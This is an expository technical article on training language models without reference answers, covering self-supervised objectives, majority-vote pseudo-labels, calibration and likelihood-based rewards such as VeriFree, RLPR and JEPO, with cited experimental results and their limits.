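# Training language models without reference answers: self-supervised objectives and their limits

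## What it means to train without a true answer

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of existing text. Developers then adjust it in post-training to make its responses useful. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three post-training methods: supervised fine-tuning on example responses, fine-tuning on people's preferences between responses, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks each answer.

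All of these methods need people to supply responses worth copying, judgements, or answer keys, and these are running short. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) points to the cost of human labels and the difficulty of getting reliable ones once models match or pass specialists. A growing body of research therefore uses substitutes, such as the probability a model gives to existing text, its confidence in its own responses, the agreement among several of its attempts, or how well its judgements fit together.

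How far one should trust a substitute depends on why the answer was missing in the first place.

### Four reasons an answer can be missing

| Why there is no answer to train on | Example prompt |
|---|---|
| A correct answer exists, but nobody recorded it | "What is 417 × 38 + 256?" |
| A correct answer exists, but nobody can check it | "Did life on Earth begin at deep-sea vents or in pools on land?" |
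| Many answers are acceptable | "Write a short story about two brothers selling their father's boat." |
| There is no fact of the matter | "True or false: voting should be compulsory." |

Later sections return to these four prompts.

The sum has one correct answer, 16,102. If a dataset lacks that answer, anyone with a calculator can supply it. So a researcher can train a model without the answer and later check how well the training worked.

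Nobody can check a model's answer about the origin of life against the true one. Life did begin somehow, possibly in neither of the ways the prompt offers, but if a training method moves a model from 60% to 95% confidence in vents, nobody can tell whether the model has improved. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a paper from Anthropic and collaborators, starts from this problem and describes good human supervision as difficult or impossible to get for models with superhuman abilities. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a milder version that appears earlier. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, they observe that as tasks approach expert difficulty, the people judging the answers may need a model's help to find the mistakes.

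A request for a short story has no single correct answer. Some stories are better than others, but readers will disagree about which. Two good stories may not share a sentence, which makes it hard to use any method that counts agreement. Voting needs a way to extract and compare answers, and He and colleagues note that many general tasks have none. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, go further and call signals computed from a model's own outputs "inapplicable or poorly suited" to open-ended instructions.

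The voting claim is easier to mishandle than the story, because it looks like the sum. A model can output "true" or "false". Its attempts can agree with one another, and its confidence can reach 95%. Every quantity that a researcher could compute for the sum is available here too, and there is nothing for it to be right about. (Whether compulsory voting raises turnout is a factual question. Whether a state *should* compel people to vote doesn't follow from the answer.)

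Some philosophers would object to the last row of the table. Moral realists hold that normative claims are true or false independently of what anyone thinks, so they would group the voting claim with the origin of life. The disagreement makes little difference to the reference answers a developer has, since neither side can produce an answer key that the other would accept. But it does change what counts as success, because a model that settles firmly on one answer might have found the correct one if there is a moral fact, and has only adopted a position if there isn't.

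### Predicting the next token

Models handle text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Write $\pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to token $x_t$ after all the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts $\theta$ to make the cross-entropy loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

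The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is 0.69 for a token given probability 0.5 and 4.6 for one given probability 0.01. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the text provides its own targets. The training program hides the next token and compares the model's prediction with it, so no annotator is needed.

In pretraining, the target is only what somebody wrote. If a web page contains the line "417 × 38 + 256 = 16,112", the loss falls as the model gets better at producing that wrong number. A *reference answer* is an answer stored in the data that training compares the model with. The *ground truth* is the correct answer, where one exists. Pretraining supplies a huge number of reference answers but doesn't guarantee that any of them match the ground truth. Because it doesn't need a ground truth, it can use short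 stories and newspaper columns about compulsory voting as easily as arithmetic.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining on different text, usually a much smaller collection of prompts with responses that someone considers good. Some newer methods instead compute a reward from the probability of existing text.

### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a slightly different picture of the model. Treat it as a *policy*, a probability distribution over whole responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

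$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A program samples from the policy by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, appending it, and repeating. If you ask for the same sum sixteen times, you may get several different answers. The response often opens with a *chain of thought*, reasoning text the model writes before its final answer.

A reward $r(x, y)$ is a number that scores a response. Training tries to raise the average reward of the responses the policy produces, and the policy gradient gives the direction in which to move the parameters:

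$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, meaning how much better a response scored than some baseline. A positive advantage pushes the response's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. The older method PPO estimates the baseline with a second network which, as Yang and colleagues point out, is commonly about as large as the policy itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) gets rid of that network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses the group's own average:

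$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Say a model attempts the sum four times and three attempts end in 16,102, the correct answer. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one about −1.73. If all four had been correct, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. This is common. In the first batch that *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) analysed for one small model, only 164 of 256 prompts drew both right and wrong responses.

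Pushing hard on a reward can drag a model a long way from the one the developer started with, and wreck abilities that the reward doesn't measure. Many training runs therefore subtract a penalty for distance:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

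The policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new one puts probability on responses that the old one found unlikely. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving. For a reward that stays fixed during training, this objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

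So the best policy is a reweighted version of the starting policy. If the starting model splits 60/40 between "vents" and "pools", and the reward is 1 for "vents" and 0 for "pools", the best policy puts 80% on "vents" with $\beta = 1$, 92% with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.99% with $\beta = 0.1$. A response with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero whatever its reward.

The arithmetic would be the same if life began in pools, because nothing in the objective or its gradient refers to truth. Yang and colleagues distinguish the reward source, which defines what the model should do more of, from the optimizer, which sets how far to move at each step. Because of this separation, researchers can replace the answer key without changing the rest of the training program, and the program will run on the voting claim without raising an error.

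### Verifiers, pseudo-labels and calibration

The reward usually comes from a *verifier*, a procedure outside the model that checks whether an answer is correct. Some verifiers compare the response with a reference answer. Others need no stored answer. A calculator can check a sum, a proof checker can check a formal proof, and a test suite can check a program, at least for the cases the tests cover. A verifier's reward is external because it depends on something beyond the model's own probabilities and samples.

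Without a verifier, a developer can train on *pseudo-labels*, which are labels that the model produces and that training treats as correct. For arithmetic, the obvious candidate is the most common answer among several samples, and majority-vote rewards build on it. Pseudo-labels are often wrong. In that first batch, Wilson and colleagues found 76 prompts on which the majority answer was incorrect.

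Ideally, the model's confidence would reveal which labels those are. *Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence, stated or implied, matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the sums where it gives its answer 80% confidence. The relation between confidence and correctness is central to the account by He and colleagues, in which training on a model's own signals succeeds when the two line up at the start and fails badly when they don't.

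Strict calibration isn't enough to make pseudo-labels reliable. Suppose a model's top answer has a 30% probability on each of a hundred hard sums and is right on thirty of them. The model is perfectly calibrated on these sums, but seventy of the pseudo-labels are wrong. Pseudo-labelling depends on the top answer being correct. Calibration helps by showing where to expect this, so that a developer can drop the doubtful cases. Neither calibration nor correctness applies to the voting claim, because the model has no accuracy there to compare with its confidence.

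These ideas are much older than language models. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a 1991 paper by Bridle, Heading and MacKay on classifiers that learn without labels. Their criterion rewarded a network for being decisive about each input while spreading its decisions evenly across the classes, and they warned that satisfying it need not produce useful behaviour. He et al. trace confidence rewards to the low-density separation principle, the assumption that a boundary between classes should run through sparsely populated regions of the data. Grandvalet and Bengio turned this into entropy minimisation in 2004, adding a term to the training loss that penalises a classifier for being unsure about unlabelled examples. Lee's pseudo-labelling of 2013 trained the classifier on its own most probable class as though it were the true one. Both methods also used labelled examples,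 which tied the classes to what people meant by them. Much of the recent work on language models uses no such examples during post-training and relies on whatever the model learned beforehand.

### How researchers test these methods

In almost every experiment in this field, researchers take a dataset that has answers, hide the answers during training, and then use them to score the result.

Wilson and colleagues isolated the effect of missing reference answers by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, twice from the same starting point. Both runs used the same mathematics problems in the same order, with 256 prompts per step and 16 responses to each, and neither used a KL penalty. One run rewarded responses that matched the reference answer, and the other rewarded responses that matched the most common answer in their group. Since only the reward differed, the gap between the two models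 measures the effect of removing the reference answers. The researchers then drew 64 responses from each model to every problem in MATH-500, a standard test set. At the end of training, the majority answer to an unseen problem was correct more often for the model trained with reference answers.

Other papers use different methods to compare training with and without reference answers. *Better, Faster* (2026) replaced reference answers with majority-vote pseudo-labels and got a clear improvement, though slightly less than with the real answers. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that its method matches training on correct labels when the model is tested on harder problems and other subjects. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also reports matching training on correct labels, on tasks that include checking grade-school mathematics solutions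 and judging whether common claims are true.

This is good evidence about the sum. He and colleagues limit their study to verifiable tasks whose labels are hard to obtain, and leave general "self-rewarding" methods out of scope. For the origin of life the evidence is indirect. Researchers can only hide answers that someone already has, so the test problems are ones people have solved, and a model's mistakes on them may differ in kind from its mistakes on unsolved problems. Wilson and colleagues give a reason for concern, since they expect self-generated labels to fail where many prompts share the same errors, as with widely held misconceptions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that its method beats human labels on tasks where models are strongly superhuman, but even that result needed correct answers for scoring. The design can't test the voting claim, because there is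 no answer to hide and later score against.

Most of these experiments also rely on more human input than the term "label-free" suggests. People selected problems with short answers that a program can compare. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) uses less human input than most. A person still picked the topics, but the model receives only their names, such as "Abstract Algebra", and writes the questions, reasoning and candidate answers itself. *Position* (2026), a paper on computer vision, argues more generally that human supervision enters unsupervised training through the data and the learning objective.

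Labels can also influence training through the decision about when to stop. He et al. found that accuracy tends to rise and then fall when a model is trained on internal rewards, which are computed only from the model's own probabilities or samples. A researcher who tracks accuracy on a labelled test and keeps the highest-scoring version of the model has therefore used the labels. A developer who has only unanswered questions would need another way to decide when to stop.

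## Existing text as the training target

Nobody can build a verifier for most of what people write, because a two-page proof, a chapter of a novel or a reply to a patient has no final answer that a program could extract. But many such texts already exist, and a *likelihood reward* uses them as training targets without a verifier. The model reasons about a prompt, and the reward depends on the probability it then assigns to the existing text.

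Using existing text as the training target removes the verifier but keeps a reference answer, which can be any continuation in the data, such as a worked solution or the next paragraph of a web page. He et al. class rewards drawn from unlabelled text as external. The reward is a probability that the model assigns to the text, but the text comes from outside the model.

### Scoring the reasoning by the text that follows

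Write a response as $y = (z, a)$, where $z$ is the chain of thought and $a$ is the answer, and let $a^*$ be the text that the data hold for prompt $x$. The training program samples a chain from the model, discards whatever answer the model went on to give, and puts $a^*$ in its place. One pass through the model then gives the probability of every token of $a^*$. The simplest likelihood reward is the logarithm of their product:

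$$R(z) = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z).$$

For the sum 417 × 38 + 256, the stored text might be "16,102". A chain that works out 417 × 38 = 15,846 and then adds 256 might give that string a probability of 0.9, for a reward of −0.11. A chain with an arithmetic error might give it a probability of 0.01, for a reward of −4.6. Nobody labels either chain, and the data needn't contain any reasoning. Statisticians call the chain a latent variable, an unrecorded quantity that helps explain the recorded text.

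*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026), a paper from Meta, sets out much of the case for this reward. The reward needs only a prompt and a continuation, so it applies to proofs and letters as easily as to sums. It is also the pretraining loss with reasoning inserted before the text, so post-training becomes a continuation of pretraining. Finally, it takes a range of values, so GRPO can still learn from a hard sum when every attempt is wrong, because the probability of 16,102 will differ from one chain of thought to another.

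There is direct evidence that the score tracks correctness. In *RLPR*, Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each of a set of prompts, had people mark them right or wrong, and kept 50 mathematical and 50 general prompts that had both correct and incorrect responses. They then measured how often each method scored a correct response above an incorrect one, where guessing would give 0.5. On the general prompts, a rule-based verifier reached 0.61, mostly because it rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, and a language model trained as a verifier reached 0.69. The probability of the reference answer reached about 0.90, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews such rewards. A hundred prompts is a small sample, but the gap is large. On the mathematical prompts, the rule-based verifier already scored 0.95, which left little room for improvement.

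### The two terms in the gradient

Training maximises the average reward over the chains the model writes, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)]$. The parameters enter this average twice. They determine which chains the model writes, and also how probable $a^*$ is after each one. The product rule therefore gives two sums:

$$\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J &= \nabla_\theta \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z) \\
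&= \sum_z \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z) + \sum_z \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z).
\end{aligned}$$

Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, both sums are averages over chains, which a program can estimate by sampling:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\underbrace{\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)}_{\text{chain term}} + \underbrace{\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)}_{\text{answer term}}\Big].$$

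The chain term is an ordinary policy gradient whose reward is the log-probability of the text. The baseline is usually the average reward of the other chains for the same prompt. Subtracting it leaves the gradient unchanged on average, because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$ averages to zero.

The answer term is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on $a^*$, with the chain added to the context, and it contains no reward. If the model writes no chain, the chain term vanishes, leaving only supervised fine-tuning.

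The answer term can also work against the chain term. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chain that ends in a total of 7 apples when the stored answer is 6. The answer term still trains the model to write 6 after that chain, and so to disregard its own reasoning. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a result consistent with this. On short-answer mathematics, their method worked best when they multiplied the answer term by at most 0.01. They suspect that a larger weight lets the model memorise the answer whatever the chain contains.

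### Variants of the reward

The main variants differ in how they turn token probabilities into a reward, which matters most for long texts. Suppose $a^*$ has 200 tokens, and the model gives each token a probability of 0.50 after chain A and 0.55 after chain B.

| Reward | Formula, for a text of $T$ tokens | Chain A | Chain B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability (VeriFree) | $\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)$ | 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁵² |
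| Mean token probability (RLPR) | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \pi_\theta(a^*_t \mid x, z, a^*_{<t})$ | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Log-probability | $\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)$ | −139 | −120 |
| Group log-probability (JEPO) | $\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z_i)$ | −120 for the pair | −120 for the pair |

VeriFree, the method of Zhou and colleagues, uses the plain probability as the reward. When only one string counts as correct, this equals the average reward from an exact-match verifier. If a chain gives 16,102 a probability of 90%, a verifier that samples an answer gives a reward of 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, while VeriFree gives 0.9 every time. Removing this sampling randomness makes the gradient estimate less noisy. VeriFree also multiplies the answer term by the same probability, so the 7-apples chain has almost no effect on what the model learns to write after it.

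Zhou and colleagues trained three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, and compared VeriFree with training on a verifier model's judgements. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many disciplines, the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the verifier. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored about the same with both methods, at 46.9% and 47.0%. The gains carried over to mathematics when the training data contained no mathematics.

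However, they had kept only questions whose answers were shorter than seven tokens. On the 200-token text, both probabilities are so small that they would round to zero in 32-bit floating point. Even with exact arithmetic, dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, wouldn't fix the method. Chain B's probability is nearly 200 million times chain A's, so the best chain in a group would receive almost all the credit.

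RLPR averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. Yu and colleagues compare a three-token answer with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 to one with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9, a difference that a synonym could cause. The products differ fivefold, while the means are 0.54 and 0.55. When they used the product (sequence likelihood) instead of the mean, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that call for theorems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%. However, the mean is not the probability of the whole text, so a text can still score well when the model assigns one of its tokens a probability near zero.

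RLPR also subtracts $r'$, the score that the reference answer gets with no chain, and clips the result to lie between 0 and 1. Since $r'$ is the same for every response to a prompt, subtracting it would have no effect by itself, because GRPO removes the group's mean anyway. The clipping does change the training, because every chain that makes the reference answer less likely than it is with no chain gets a reward of zero. Averaged over seven benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 53.6% with RLPR, 52.6% with a rule-based verifier and 49.4% with Yu and colleagues' reproduction of VeriFree. Margins of about a point should be treated with caution, since *Checking the Checkers* notes that the same method scores differently in different papers, depending on what graded the answers.

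The log-probability stays usable at any length, but its average understates how well the model predicts the text. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)\big] \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z)\big] = \log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x).$$

Suppose the model writes two chains equally often, and the answer has a probability of 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other. The answer's overall probability is 0.5, whose logarithm is −0.69, but the average of the two logarithms is −1.20. Maximising that average is therefore a somewhat different goal from making the answer probable, and it over-penalises chains that give the answer a low probability.

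Tang and colleagues' method, JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization), reduces the gap by averaging the probabilities of $n$ chains before taking the logarithm. Their main runs used four chains. In this example, the expected value of the objective rises from −1.20 with one chain to −0.95 with two and −0.80 with four, and it approaches −0.69 as $n$ grows.

The group version also assigns credit differently. If a group contains one good chain and one bad one, the plain log-probability gives them advantages of +2.20 and −2.20. JEPO compares the log of the group's average probability with the log of the other chains' average, which gives +1.61 to the good chain and −0.59 to the bad one. Its answer term weights each chain by its share of the group's total probability, here 90% and 10%. This weighting largely removes the 7-apples problem, which is serious when every chain counts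 equally.

On MATH, a standard set of competition problems, Tang and colleagues compared JEPO with reinforcement learning that used a symbolic checker. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, JEPO did worse on the training problems and about as well on unseen ones. It did slightly better than the checker-based method with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

NOVER, another variant, ranks the chains in a group by the perplexity of the reference text, so only their order matters and the scale problem disappears. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 2 means the uncertainty of a coin toss at each token. According to the formula Yang and colleagues give, NOVER also divides the average loss by $1 + \log|z|$ for a chain of $|z|$ tokens, so if two chains make the text equally predictable, the longer one gets the better score. This counteracts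 an important tendency towards short chains.

All of these rewards give one score to a whole chain, although a chain usually contains both good and bad steps. In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) add a correction for each token. They show the model the correct answer, measure the probability it then assigns to each token of the chain, and compare this with the starting model's probability without the answer. Tokens that fit the answer get more of the credit. They cap the correction so that it can't change the sign of the chain's advantage.

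Their experiment also compares the underlying rewards on the same training data. Across seven mathematics and science tests, a correct-or-incorrect reward averaged 31.48% and the log-likelihood reward 31.49%. Across four general tests, where one would expect verifiers to struggle, the likelihood reward led by 36.37% to 34.56%. The token-level correction raised the likelihood reward's average to 33.97% in mathematics and science and to 37.04% on the general tests. More than half of the gain in mathematics and science came from AMC23, a small contest set.

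### Text that answers no question

All the methods described so far start from questions with stored answers. Most text has neither, but several groups have still derived rewards from it.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, turn next-token prediction into a reasoning task. The model reasons before it predicts a token and gets a reward if the prediction matches the text. They report that next-token accuracy keeps improving as training compute grows, and that the resulting model is a strong starting point for further reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses a longer target than a single token, the next segment of the text.

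A reward for matching tokens pays the model for predictions it could have made without thinking. *RLP* (2025) pays only for the improvement. For a token $x_t$ in any document, the reward compares the prediction after a chain with a baseline prediction $\bar p$ made without one:

$$r(z) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z) - \log \bar p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

If a web page contains the line "417 × 38 + 256 = 16,102", reasoning helps a model predict the digits after the equals sign much more than the equals sign itself. The reward is the information gained by reasoning, which a program can compute at every position in a corpus. *RLP* proves a Jensen bound like JEPO's for this setting and shows that the bound is exact when the prediction doesn't depend on the chain of thought, so a model can close the gap in Jensen's inequality by ignoring its own reasoning.

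Stories are a harder test because nobody could predict a chapter word for word. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, collected recently published books with summaries of each chapter. One model reads information about the story so far and writes a plan for the next chapter. A story-generator model then assigns a probability to the actual next chapter, once with the plan and once without it. The reward, which they call VR-CLI, is the improvement in perplexity from adding the plan. For a published story about two brothers and their father's boat, a plan in which the younger brother secretly wants to keep the boat would earn a reward if it made the actual next chapter easier to predict.

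Gurung and Lapata trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters this way, and expert judges strongly preferred the resulting chapters to those of the baselines. This is important evidence because the training target was one author's chapter, but the judges assessed how good the writing seemed to them, not its likelihood.

A plan can also earn a reward while containing little information. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which builds on VR-CLI, gives the example of a plan that only promises an interesting chapter. It addresses this with a contrastive term that subtracts from the reward when the plan also makes a random chapter from another book more likely.

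DuPO, described by Yang and colleagues, uses the prompt itself as the existing text. It splits a query into a known part and an unknown part, and rewards an answer that lets the model reconstruct the unknown part. In the earlier sum, 417 × 38 + 256, the unknown part could be 256. From the answer 16,102 and the known product 417 × 38, the model can recover 16,102 − 15,846 = 256. The wrong answer 16,112 would give 266 instead, which would lower the reward. The method needs no answer key, but the same model both produces the answer and reconstructs the unknown part. If it miscalculates 417 × 38 as 15,856 in both steps, it will answer 16,112, recover 256 and receive the full reward.

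### How the rewards compare on short and long answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of likelihood rewards. They trained two models of about 3 billion parameters each, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, on four datasets. MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000) have short answers. NuminaProof contains mathematical proofs, and Alpaca contains everyday instructions with mostly long responses. Each of these two has about 50,000 examples. The baselines were reinforcement learning with a verifier and supervised fine-tuning on the answers without a chain of thought.

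For the short answers, each cell below gives the percentage accuracy when the model always picks the most probable next token, followed by the perplexity of the reference answer.

| | Verifier | Probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 / 13.87 | 44.2 / 7.14 | 44.0 / 2.95 | 43.3 / 2.21 | 14.4 / 2.63 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 / 8.25 | 56.5 / 5.85 | 57.4 / 1.97 | 56.8 / 1.55 | 18.3 / 1.99 |
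| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 / 16.89 | 31.8 / 10.28 | 30.8 / 3.71 | 32.4 / 2.30 | 9.9 / 2.74 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 / 34.85 | 38.7 / 15.28 | 39.2 / 2.33 | 37.9 / 1.80 | 11.5 / 2.14 |

The likelihood rewards matched or slightly beat the verifier on accuracy, except in the last row, where the difference is well within the noise of two training runs. However, this verifier accepted only exact matches with the stored string. A symbolic checker, which would treat 1.6 and 8/5 as equal, would be a stronger baseline. JEPO, which they could only run efficiently with four chains per prompt, did about as well as the plain log-probability, and they concluded that its extra complexity wasn't worthwhile in their setting.

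The perplexities differ far more. Under a probability reward, a model gains almost nothing by raising the probability of the correct answer from zero to 0.01, so the reward barely penalizes it for being confidently wrong. Under a log-probability reward, the same increase brings an enormous gain, so the model learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer. But when Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled answers at random instead of taking the most probable token, the models trained on log-probability were 7 to 13 points less accurate than those trained with the verifier, because the probability they kept on other answers now produced mistakes. Models trained on plain probability were at most two points less accurate than the verifier-trained models under sampling. The better reward for short answers therefore depends on how the developer will use the model.

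Log-probability also beat fine-tuning on perplexity in all four rows. The chain of thought was really helping the model to predict the answers.

It stopped helping on long answers. Each cell below gives the perplexity of the reference text, followed by the average chain length in tokens. Fine-tuning shows a length of 5 because the count includes formatting.

| | Before training | Probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability | JEPO | Fine-tuning |
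|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, NuminaProof | 3.62 / 474 | 3.62 / 470 | 3.05 / 9 | 3.04 / 9 | 3.04 / 34 | 3.04 / 5 |
| Qwen, NuminaProof | 3.27 / 226 | 3.27 / 225 | 2.78 / 10 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.78 / 14 | 2.77 / 5 |
| Llama, Alpaca | 3.85 / 134 | 4.84 / 59 | 2.59 / 9 | 2.56 / 14 | 2.57 / 15 | 2.56 / 5 |
| Qwen, Alpaca | 4.04 / 84 | 3.66 / 17 | 2.46 / 15 | 2.44 / 17 | 2.45 / 17 | 2.44 / 5 |

The probability reward did not improve the models at proofs, as expected from the arithmetic for 200 tokens. The log-probability rewards did, but only to the level of fine-tuning, and the models almost stopped writing chains of reasoning. A Llama model that had written 474 tokens of reasoning before a proof now wrote about 9, including formatting. Without the chain, only the answer term is left, and training on that term is the same as fine-tuning.

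### Why the chain of thought disappears

The starting models are part of the explanation. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that these models predicted the reference text better straight after the question than after their own chain of thought. They also sampled 1,000 chains for each of 100 problems to see how length related to reward. The two were barely related across all the proof problems together, but within a single problem, longer chains tended to give the stored proof a lower log-probability. Training compares chains only with others for the same prompt, so it favours shorter ones from the first step. On long answers the chains never grew back, whereas on MATH and DeepScaleR they shortened at first and then lengthened as the models learned to reason usefully.

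A stronger KL penalty and an explicit penalty for short chains both kept the chains long, but made the predictions worse. The researchers then fine-tuned a model to write reference answers after its own chains, so that reinforcement learning would start from a model already trained with a chain before the answer. The chains now settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the perplexity still only matched that of fine-tuning.

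Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two hypotheses but don't choose between them. Long chains may take longer to train because it is hard to tell which of several hundred tokens helped. Or a model may reason internally while it writes a long answer, and a seven-token answer is too short for that. The Jensen gap may also contribute, because a model can raise the average log-probability by making its predictions independent of the chain, and an empty chain does this perfectly. But the gap can't be the main cause, because JEPO has a smaller gap and its chains on the proofs still shrank to 34 and 14 tokens.

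JEPO's original experiments had a different result. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on a collection of 58,088 proofs, some of which they held out for testing. At both sizes, JEPO gave unseen proofs a higher likelihood than fine-tuning did after the same number of passes through the data, and the likelihood levelled off at a higher value. They describe the chains of thought as high-level outlines, so the model still had to work out the proof. This may be why the answer term needed a weight of about 1, whereas they had set it close to zero for short answers. Without the answer term, the likelihood levelled off at a lower value.

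Kwiatkowski and colleagues say the important difference is that Tang and colleagues trained about ten times longer, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Tang and colleagues also used larger models, and nobody has varied these factors one at a time. For the same number of passes, JEPO also uses more computation than fine-tuning, because it samples four reasoning chains for every proof while fine-tuning samples none. The two results are compatible if reasoning before a long text helps only after long training with a lot of computation. For a developer with an ordinary budget, fine-tuning on the same texts would be the sensible first choice.

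Both teams measured the likelihood that the models assigned to human-written proofs. They did not check whether the models had become better at proving things, because even frontier models were unreliable graders of proofs when Tang and colleagues ran their experiments.

### One author's wording and one author's mistakes

The main objection to likelihood rewards is that they measure how closely an answer resembles one author's text. They give too little credit to correct answers that are worded differently, and they train the model to reproduce the text's mistakes.

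The worry about wording has some experimental support. Tang and colleagues also trained 70-billion-parameter models on about 22,000 mathematics problems, at least 40% of which had answers that a symbolic checker couldn't handle. Reinforcement learning with the checker raised the model's accuracy but didn't increase the likelihood it assigned to the stored answers on unseen problems. The model was learning to give correct answers in forms other than the stored one, so its progress didn't show up in that likelihood.

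A partial reply follows from the way training uses the reward. The log-probability of a text splits into two parts, one for its content and one for its wording given that content:

$$\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, z) = \log \pi_\theta(\text{content} \mid x, z) + \log \pi_\theta(\text{wording} \mid \text{content}, x, z).$$

Training compares chains for the same prompt and the same text. If the wording is equally hard to predict after every chain, its contribution cancels and only the content affects the gradient. This assumption is reasonable for a number or a short phrase. Zhou and colleagues tested it by adding other correct forms of each answer to a mathematics dataset, and accuracy rose only slightly. The assumption is much weaker for long texts. At the perplexities in the Meta experiments, a 200-token stretch of proof has a log-probability of roughly −200, most of which probably reflects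 phrasing and the order of steps. A chain that contains the key idea might gain a few units, but it could gain as many by happening to use notation like that of the text's author.

Another reply is to stop scoring the whole text. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, use a language model to pick out the key points that a reference response makes and a few keywords for each, which come to about 15% of the text. For key point $m$, let $K_z^m$ be the sequence of keywords in the reference and $K_y^m$ the sequence in the model's response (here $z$ stands for the reference, not a chain of thought). The content reward is the average overlap over $M$ key points, where LCS is the longest common subsequence:

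$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\mathrm{len}\big(\mathrm{LCS}(K_z^m, K_y^m)\big)}{\max\big(\mathrm{len}(K_z^m),\, \mathrm{len}(K_y^m)\big)}.$$

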